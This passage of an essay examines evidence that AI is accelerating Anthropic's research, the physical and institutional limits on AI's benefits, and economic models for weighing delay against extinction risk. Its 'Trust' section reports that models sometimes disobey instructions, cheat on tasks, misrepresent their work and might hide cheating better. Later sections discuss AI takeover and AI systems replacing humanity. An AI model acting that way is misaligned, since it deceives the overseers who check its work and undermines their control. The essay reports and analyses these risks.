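The acceleration is more striking because the baseline falls almost entirely after April 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, progress across the industry had already nearly doubled in speed. Much of the new acceleration was invisible from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the trend, but that the internal models make this interpretation hard to believe.

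METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. A company can also speed up because it buys more chips, hires more people or fixes a problem in its training, as may have happened with OpenAI's pretraining.

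If the guess is right, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. With Greenblatt's weights, that would take the equivalent of 2.6 times as much research labour. Fully delegating 26% of the work to AI can't produce that increase unless AI's extra output on those tasks makes up for the shortage of human work on the others. So either AI also makes people much faster at the rest of their jobs, or METR has overestimated AI's contribution. The first explanation seems more likely, since most researchers now hand large parts of their coding to AI even on projects they direct closely.

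All of this calls for caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions, but outsiders can't check how it got from the evidence to the conclusions. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration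 by a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it made a borderline case sound settled.

Expectations also proved too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

### How close this is to a self-sustaining loop

Doubling the pace of progress is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's staff and compute also grew during that year, and the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe has to continue even if staff and compute stop growing. That depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to research.

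In Jones's equation, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4 as before, each doubling of AI technology has to raise research output by 59% to keep progress at a constant rate. If AI currently multiplies research output by 1.35, the multiplier has to exceed 2.14 after the next doubling for progress to speed up. If it only reaches 1.7, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this response directly, as the percentage by which research output rises when AI improves by 1%. Tadepalli instead derives it from assumptions about individual tasks. The direct approach needs fewer assumptions, but it can't make as much use of historical data. Chan and colleagues rely on this work to conclude that automation is still below the threshold but probably getting close.

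METR's findings make that conclusion look more plausible, but they don't establish that the loop has started. Mowshowitz reads the report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, and he thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The rapid growth in a company's compute that makes r hard to estimate could also hide a bottleneck, which would appear as soon as that growth stopped.

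In another extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues tentatively estimate that AI will automate projects lasting months in mid-2028. Either date could be right, but both are based on the assumption that the remaining work resembles the work AI has already taken over. The tests of judgement are the main reason to doubt that assumption.

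### Which limits are limits of intelligence

Weak research judgement is the clearest case of limited intelligence holding back AI research. On present evidence, models seem better at carrying out a plan than at judging whether it is worthwhile. Failure at difficult debugging is another case, but it looks more temporary because debugging resembles the tasks on which AI has been improving fastest.

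Poor judgement need not stop progress, because developers can compensate by running more experiments. A model that can't tell which of two proposals is better can try both, but that doubles the compute needed, and testing a thousand proposals takes far more. Some of what looks like a shortage of chips is therefore due to a lack of intelligence, and better judgement would relieve some of the compute bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu worry about.

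People can also supply the judgement themselves, and at present they mostly do. But the leading companies have only a few thousand such people, and each can supervise a limited number of projects. If choosing directions and assessing results takes 10% of research work and only people can do it, research output could still rise tenfold before human intelligence became the scarce input again.

Even brilliant models would face other limits. Training runs take months, and experiments need chips. An agent may also lack information that an employee picked up in a conversation last year, and giving it better notes might help more than making it more intelligent.

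Trust is harder to classify. Chan and colleagues report that models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to check it. For example, the roughly 1,000 runs in METR's own evaluations could in theory finish in a day, but they usually take one to two weeks, partly because of technical faults and partly because several people review the runs that look like cheating. A more intelligent model might make fewer mistakes, but it could also be better at hiding its cheating, which would make the checking take longer.

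## What besides intelligence keeps goods scarce

Even a brilliant AI would face many more delays outside the laboratory, in hospitals, factories and government offices. These delays determine how much scarcity a more intelligent AI could remove and how soon, and therefore how much people lose by waiting for it. People lose little by waiting for an AI that couldn't have helped them yet.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

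Economists define the marginal return to labor or land as how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or field. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies the idea to intelligence, asking how much a task benefits when whoever does it becomes more intelligent. The return is high for a mathematician stuck on a proof and almost zero for a builder waiting for concrete to set.

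Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects five things to limit what it could do:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until the last one ends.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
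- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- **People and institutions.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and a well-behaved AI would not override them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some energy.

Only the physical laws are absolute. Given time, intelligence can find ways around the other limits, for instance by replacing an animal experiment with one on cells or building an instrument to collect the missing data. Amodei therefore expects the avoidable limits to matter most at first.

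In biology and medicine, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that over half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing, and that better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. His best evidence is that some of these discoveries went unnoticed for a long time. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. The same few people also tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck.

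The CRISPR story does show that the missing piece can be an idea, but it is told in hindsight. Bacteria have many odd features, and a biologist in 1990 would have had to guess which one was worth years of work. Scientists who succeed repeatedly may also owe some of their success to the money and equipment that a first success attracts. Amodei himself says the tenfold figure is a guess, and he runs a company that sells AI.

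William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse get a similar speed from a growth model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. Their conservative projection for AI is ten-million-fold growth, which far exceeds that requirement even after they allow another factor of ten for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

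That allowance makes sense where extra thinking can replace some of the experiments, through better designs, simulations or a second look at old data. But researchers can answer some questions only by giving people a drug and waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out, correctly, that the world could make a century's worth of progress overall even if medicine stood still, so a patient can infer very little about medical progress from their average.

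They expect a century of progress to more than double average incomes. Much greater abundance would take what they call an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots and factories, and output doubles every few years or even months. Energy supply would not limit this growth soon, because humanity produces only about 0.01% as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight. But the explosion would start slowly, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

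### One medicine, from laboratory to patient

Deucravacitinib (Sotyktu) is a pill for psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, permission to test it in people took effect on 6 November 2016. Testing then took 1,770 days and the FDA's review another 366. The table compares this with Vyvgart, which treats a muscle-weakening disease (dates from FDA, 2024), and Korsuva, which relieves itching in dialysis patients (dates from FDA, 2023).

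| Medicine | Testing in people | FDA review | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vyvgart | 1,344 days | 366 days | 4.7 years |
| Sotyktu | 1,770 days | 366 days | 5.8 years |
| Korsuva | 4,381 days | 244 days | 12.7 years |

These figures leave out discovery, which comes before any testing in people. Suppose discovering Sotyktu took five years. The whole process would then have taken 10.8 years, and an AI that made discovery instant would have cut it to 5.8. If discovery took ten years, the same AI would have cut the total from 15.8 years to 5.8. So even instant discovery would have made this medicine arrive only about two or three times as quickly.

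AI could help more by choosing better candidates. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which takes its figures from the FDA, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, which tests safety in 20 to 100 people. About 33% of those pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25–30% of the remaining drugs pass phase 3, which involves up to 3,000 patients. Multiplied together, these rates mean that 6–7% of candidates become medicines, or about one in 14 to 17. If AI picked only drugs that work, the same number of candidates would yield about fifteen times as many medicines. No single medicine would arrive sooner, and companies would have to pay for about four times as many phase 3 trials.

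Drug trials might also get shorter. Amodei attributes much of their length to drugs that barely work, because distinguishing a small benefit from chance takes a huge study. As a rule of thumb, doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. The first COVID vaccines were approved in nine months, and Amodei thinks AI-designed drugs could get through the whole process in about a year.

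COVID vaccines were unusually easy to test because the disease was spreading so fast that a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people soon appeared. A trial of a very effective drug needs fewer patients, but each patient still has to take the drug long enough for doctors to see the result and any side effects. That can take months for psoriasis. It could take decades for a drug against ageing, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the outcome.

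### When a delay in AI delays a treatment

Even when drug trials take years, a delay in AI makes patients wait longer for drugs that only AI can discover. If AI discovers such a drug at the start of 2030, then on Sotyktu's timetable patients get it in late 2035. If AI arrives a year later, they get it in late 2036, because the trials take just as long.

The loss is smaller if human researchers would have found the drug anyway. If they would have found it three months after the AI, a year's delay in AI makes patients wait three months longer.

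A delay in AI doesn't hold up a drug that is already in trials, unless AI would have sped up the trials. Suppose a drug has four years of testing left and AI can double the pace. With AI available now, testing ends in two years. If AI arrives a year late, one year of testing happens at the old pace and the remaining three take a year and a half, so patients wait six months longer. If AI sped up testing tenfold, the same delay would make them wait almost eleven months longer.

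A delay in AI progress can also have no effect on when a good becomes available, if something else takes longer. If a treatment needs a factory that won't open until 2033, patients will wait until at least then whether AI perfects the recipe in 2031 or 2032.

Pausing AI would therefore do the most medical harm for diseases that have no promising drug candidate yet. Alzheimer's may be one of these, since researchers still don't understand what causes it. The harm would also come late, which makes it easy for a government to overlook. In the Sotyktu example, a pause in 2030 takes nothing from patients until the end of 2035.

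### What AI has added so far

By October 2026, the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that acts on the enzyme TYK2, as Sotyktu does. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib* reported the drug's first successful phase 3 trials in December 2025. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the FDA's decision.

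Zasocitinib does seem to be a real improvement. In June, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported that the drug had beaten Sotyktu in a direct comparison. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*).

It is harder to tell how much of this is due to AI. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. The trial compared two pills, so it can't show whether chemists without AI would have found the better one, or when. Some other AI candidates have failed in early trials, but that is weak evidence too, since most drugs fail.

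The evidence on productivity is thinner and older. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which assumes that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. Nobody measured the extra output directly, and both the models and people's habits have changed a lot since.

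### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor think such modest effects are normal. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect large economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because the benefits arrive only in the last stage. If they are right, society would lose very little from a year's pause in frontier research, because it would still be catching up with the models it already had.

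Their best historical evidence is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by bringing it into buildings designed for an older source of power. Productivity rose after they rearranged whole factories around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more freedom, all of which took trial and error.

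The need for safety causes further delay. AlphaZero mastered a game in only hours, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. In hospitals, a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

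These cases are less decisive than they look. An intelligent reviewer might have spotted the flaw in the sepsis tool, and redesigning a factory depends partly on intelligence. Some industries also change much faster than factories did, as Anthropic's switch to AI-written code shows. Medicine may be another partial exception, since Amodei observes that doctors and patients generally use a drug once it is approved.

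Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for knowledge that requires experiments on people, such as the effects of a drug or an economic policy. Society limits those experiments because they can hurt people, and it would have good reason to keep doing so no matter how intelligent the experimenter was.

### The slowest tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why each new use of AI takes time. Charles Jones, whose equation is behind most growth models of AI, instead attributes slow growth to the few tasks that machines can't do, which hold back all the tasks that depend on them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his favourite evidence: a desk computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

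Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the economy's tasks. Software is about 2% of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, an infinite supply of it raises GDP by only 2%. Half of all paid labour accounts for about a third of GDP, and if AI did that work infinitely well, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3. But the result is very sensitive to σ. GDP would rise by 50% if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

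The formula also counts replaced workers as idle, though many would find other work, and it leaves out new ideas that AI comes up with. Jones and Tonetti's full model includes both workers moving between tasks and AI helping with research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, annual growth rises to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

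To set up the model, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a step they call "heroic". Based on its answers, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, and the first forecast loses much of its support.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti expect. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) explains that economists and AI researchers disagree largely about how serious these bottlenecks are. Past computers could take over only a few kinds of task, so the record since the 1970s is good evidence about partial automation but much weaker evidence about machines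 that can do nearly everything.

GDP is also a poor measure of some kinds of scarcity. A cheap pill that cured a chronic disease could lower GDP by ending years of expensive treatment. Slow income growth would therefore not rule out fast progress in health, as long as clinical trials kept pace with new treatments.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward, because growth takes off only after nearly all of an economy's links improve, while an attacker needs to break only one. For example, Chan and colleagues write that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Where this is true, people lose less from a short delay than the eventual benefits suggest, provided that they use the time to prepare.

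### Scarcity that better technology would not end

A child can die of malaria because no good enough vaccine exists, because nobody paid to deliver one, or because a war closed the road to the clinic. Faster science directly addresses only the first cause. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei is more confident that AI can invent cures than that it can close this gap, because poverty also depends on corruption and weak institutions. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

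His "dream scenario" for incomes is growth of 20% a year in developing countries. If income per person grew that fast in sub-Saharan Africa, it would reach about $12,400 after ten years and the current American level after twenty. East Asia's most successful economies grew about 10% a year.

Rich countries could also fail to share the gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an intelligence explosion might leave most of the new wealth with a few people, because income would go mainly to the owners of land and capital once AI did most of the work. Governments could correct this through taxes and public services, but that is a political choice, and getting the technology a year earlier would not ensure that they made it.

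Conflict is even harder to solve, because each side can use the same tools. Amodei expects AI to improve health but sees no strong reason to expect it to advance peace or democracy in the same way, and he worries that it will make propaganda and surveillance more effective.

Technology cannot make status less scarce. However rich a city becomes, only a tenth of its people can be in the richest tenth, and only a few can own the house with the best view. An earlier intelligence explosion helps someone get these things only if it moves them up the ranking, which moves someone else down.

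Better technology can sometimes solve a distribution problem, though. Amodei points out that a malaria vaccine that worked after a single dose would be far easier to deliver than treatment for every new infection. Where such an invention could make up for a weak health service, a delay in AI would hurt the people whom existing medicine fails to reach.

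## How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

If AI could bring forward the cure for a deadly disease, anyone who slows AI down lets some patients die, even though nobody can say which ones. This objection to slowing AI holds even if clinical trials are slow, because a cure that AI discovers decades early would still reach patients decades early.

Many people who accept this argument still want AI to advance more slowly, because a catastrophe would kill the same patients along with everyone else. They disagree with those who want faster progress about how much risk of extinction a given benefit justifies.

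In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett, who wants to accelerate AI, writes that he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

That figure looks too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, and AI would not have saved all of them. But correcting the figure changes neither conclusion. With 8.2 billion people alive, a ten-point cut in risk saves 820 million lives in expectation, far more than the 62 million who die in a year. A one-point cut saves only 82 million, far fewer than the 620 million who would die in ten years. If AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would save as many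 lives as it lost if it cut the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point. If AI could prevent only half of those deaths, a cut of less than 0.4 points would be enough.

### The case for waiting millions of years

This calculation counts only people who are alive now. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counts everyone who might ever live, and begins with what looks like an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes our own, has around 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the population would be 10^23, and each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

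Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste a tiny fraction of the time available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. If the settled future would last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of it. A one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction would lose the same amount in expectation. Bostrom therefore considers a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk worth more than ten million years of delay. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a billion.

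The number of future people cancels out of this comparison, because the losses from delay and from extinction are both proportional to it. Doubts about whether anyone will settle other galaxies therefore weaken the argument less than they might seem to. The argument does require a very long future whose later years count as much as its early ones. If a planner discounts future welfare by 1% a year, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so it must reduce extinction risk by about one percentage point to be justified.

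### If only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, people who never come to exist lose nothing. A delay in AI would change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be born, and few of them could say that the delay had made their lives worse. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that if humanity went extinct, each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life. He considered that a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not automatically outweigh everything else.

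The calculation changes again if some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from a far more advanced civilisation. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, and those people might gain billions of years of experience. Extinction would then deprive existing people of far more than 40 years of life, but so would dying of old age shortly before a treatment for ageing arrived. They would therefore want AI to be safe and to come soon.

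The two views can therefore support very different policies even if everyone agrees about the danger. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points if only existing people count, but by one in a billion on Bostrom's impersonal view. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates how long existing people should be willing to wait.

### Barnett's objections

Barnett thinks nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty years, and no sensible government would start a war based on a calculation that it would benefit people in a billion years. He therefore bases his case on nearer effects, such as better medicine and higher incomes.

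In a comment on Barnett's essay, Charlie Guthmann argues that Barnett can't claim ignorance of the harms while taking the benefits for granted, since slow drug development could delay those benefits. Guthmann adds that some long-range predictions are easier than others. Five million years ago, an observer who knew that humans were coming could not have predicted many details, but might have guessed that chimpanzees would do badly.

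The long-term effects of extinction are more predictable than those of most outcomes, because extinction is permanent. It is harder to predict whether a delay would make extinction less likely, since that depends on what researchers and governments would do in the next few years.

Barnett's most original objection is that AI systems that killed humanity might go on to build a civilisation and settle the galaxies themselves, whereas an asteroid could end all complex life on Earth. He thinks that outcome would be a terrible disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not the loss of the whole future that Bostrom had in mind.

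Denkenberger, another commenter, answers that the choice would still matter enormously unless the values of the AI and human civilisations differed by no more than one part in a billion. Barnett replies that preventing a takeover might only postpone the loss of human control, perhaps by a very short time on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger responds that even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control permanently would leave astronomical stakes.

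Denkenberger's arithmetic is right, but it still requires a judgement about which civilisation would be better, and many people will be reluctant to let a one-in-a-billion chance decide what happens to everyone now alive. Toby Tremlett replies, more practically, that someone could use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could survive without people. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail, and there would be no AI civilisation either.

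Even if Barnett is right about replacement, the risk may not be worth taking. His objection removes future people from the comparison but leaves the eight billion alive now, so a one-year delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a percentage point.

Barnett doubts that a delay would achieve even that. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is a good reason to expect developers to fix ordinary faults in AI, but it is much less reassuring about extinction, because nobody would be left to investigate what went wrong. The commenter titotal also points out that people adapt more easily to a technology when it changes gradually.

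A possible compromise is to speed up specialised medical tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, while slowing down general-purpose AI. Barnett expects this to give up most of the benefit, because medical progress depends on the whole economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because these also required large plants for liquefying helium. General-purpose AI could help with all of this work, but Barnett believes the same breadth makes it dangerous.

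### Trading growth for risk

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) combines the benefits and danger of AI in a single calculation. In its model, a planner decides how long humanity should use a powerful but dangerous AI. Each year the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a probability δ (delta) that everyone dies.

Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. One more year of AI raises consumption by g but brings a chance δ of losing lives worth v. The planner should therefore keep using AI as long as

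δ × v < g

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the planner should run AI until v reaches 10. If δ is 2%, the limit is 5, and v is already above that, so the planner should never turn AI on.

People value their lives more highly as they get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. How quickly this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction.

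If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the last, and well-being can never rise above a certain ceiling. The limit then comes after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. The difference between accepting a 4% risk and a 33% risk comes entirely from how much people would enjoy being very rich.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for the average American and 0.8% for someone with twice the average. But everyone would face the same risk of extinction, whoever made the decision. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more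 willing to gamble than the average person.

### The cut-off risk

In a second model, Jones gives the planner a single choice between using AI permanently and never using it. The danger is now a one-time chance of extinction at the start. The highest acceptable risk is

cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if humanity survives)

For example, if successful AI would make the future 25% better, the planner should accept a risk of up to 20%, since an 80% chance of a future worth 1.25 has the same expected value as a guaranteed future worth 1.

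With γ at 2 and today's consumption counted as 1, Jones's equation for total welfare is

welfare = 7 ÷ (1% + death rate) − 1 ÷ (1% + death rate + growth rate)

The first term would be total welfare if everyone had unlimited consumption, and the second subtracts what they lose by consuming less. The 1% is the discount rate after adjusting for births. Jones assumes that without AI, 1% of people die each year and consumption grows by 2% a year, which gives welfare of 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare rises to 342, so the cut-off is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%.

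Suppose AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, welfare rises to 458 and the cut-off to 29%.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

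Longer life makes such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A third car is worth much less to its owner than the first, but in this model a year of life at 150 is worth as much as one at 50, apart from the discount for having to wait. Lower mortality from causes such as cancer also directly offsets the risk from AI, since a person cares about the total chance of dying.

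When γ is exactly 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust the top row of the table.

### Growth without AI, and the option of a pause

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing as soon as the planner turns AI off. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's work and lets the economy keep growing at 2% a year without AI, which makes AI less necessary. With γ close to 1, growth of 10% under AI and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner should now use AI for 15 years instead of 37. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner should not use it at all.

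Houlden also considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In this scenario AI raises growth to 30%, so a pause delays large gains. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is close to 1 and either the planner discounts the future very little or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4% in some others.

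Houlden looks for the best length of pause when each year of waiting lowers the risk by 10% or 20%. The original results suggested that a pause was worthwhile only under fairly special conditions. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, which had found the best answer near its starting point instead of the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in cases where the original table showed no pause. A short pause can do more harm than good even when a much longer one would be worthwhile, so the results for six months are weak evidence about a pause of many years.

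All of this assumes that waiting reduces the risk. Houlden notes that a pause would need to come with investment in safety research, since stopping alone is unlikely to make AI safer.

### Spending money on safety

Society could also try to make AI safer without delaying it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates what this would be worth to people alive today. American government agencies spend up to about $10 million to prevent one death. On that basis, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the average American produces in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

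In Jones's central case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP on safety would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the planner also cares about as many future people as are alive today, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

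Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the danger, the effectiveness of spending and the other uncertain inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. For the United States, spending at least 1% would mean more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

The result depends heavily on how effectively spending reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the central case, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones also chose the ranges himself, so the 65% is not a probability. The model does show that a person can support large spending on safety without believing that catastrophe is likely or caring about future generations. Patients would also lose less from this spending than from a pause, unless the spending took researchers or chips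 away from medicine.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

Nobody has observed how people would value an income fifty times today's, so any choice of γ for such a rich world is partly a guess. Houlden cites Trammell's point that new products may also raise the ceiling on well-being. A king a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics with any amount of gold. If AI invents new kinds of goods as well as supplying more of the old ones, consumption may justify more risk than Jones's figures for γ of 2 or 3 imply.

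Longer life has an even greater effect. In Jones's model with γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify a 26% risk even if the economy kept growing at its usual 2%. Almost all of the 29% cut-off therefore comes from the extra years of life. If slow clinical trials delayed the fall in the death rate by 20 years, the cut-off with 10% growth would still be about 23%. But if AI brought wealth without a medical breakthrough, the cut-off would return to 4.9%.

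The effect of who counts on the cut-off is more complicated. If only existing people count and they value every year of their lives equally, the cut-off for 10% growth and a halved death rate is 52%, because doubling everyone's life is worth roughly an even chance of losing it. An impersonal view is much more cautious only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. When Jones gives the future more weight, the cut-off for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, but rises from 30% to 91% with them.

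Jones and Bostrom seem to disagree because they are comparing different things. Bostrom compares reaching an advanced future now with reaching it later, while Jones compares having AI with never having it, in which case every future generation would miss out on the longer lives. Jones's model also keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. And it assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and assuming so would lower the cut-offs.

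Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until AI is safer. Waiting can be better even when the risk is far below his cut-off for using AI. With γ of 2, 10% growth and a halved death rate, that cut-off is a 29% risk of extinction. If using AI now carried a 10% risk, it would be better than never using it, but waiting a year would be better still if that reduced the risk to 9.5%.

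## Bostrom's model of how long to wait

In February 2026, Bostrom published a series of models of how long society should wait for AI to become safer if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal heart disease. Operating today might kill the patient, but the patient might also die during a long wait for a better surgeon.

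In the simplest models, society launches superintelligence on a single date. The launch either kills everyone or gives everyone medicine that stops ageing. Bostrom leaves future generations for a later analysis, along with what he calls arcane matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Now or never

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when

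(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x has to be below about 97%.

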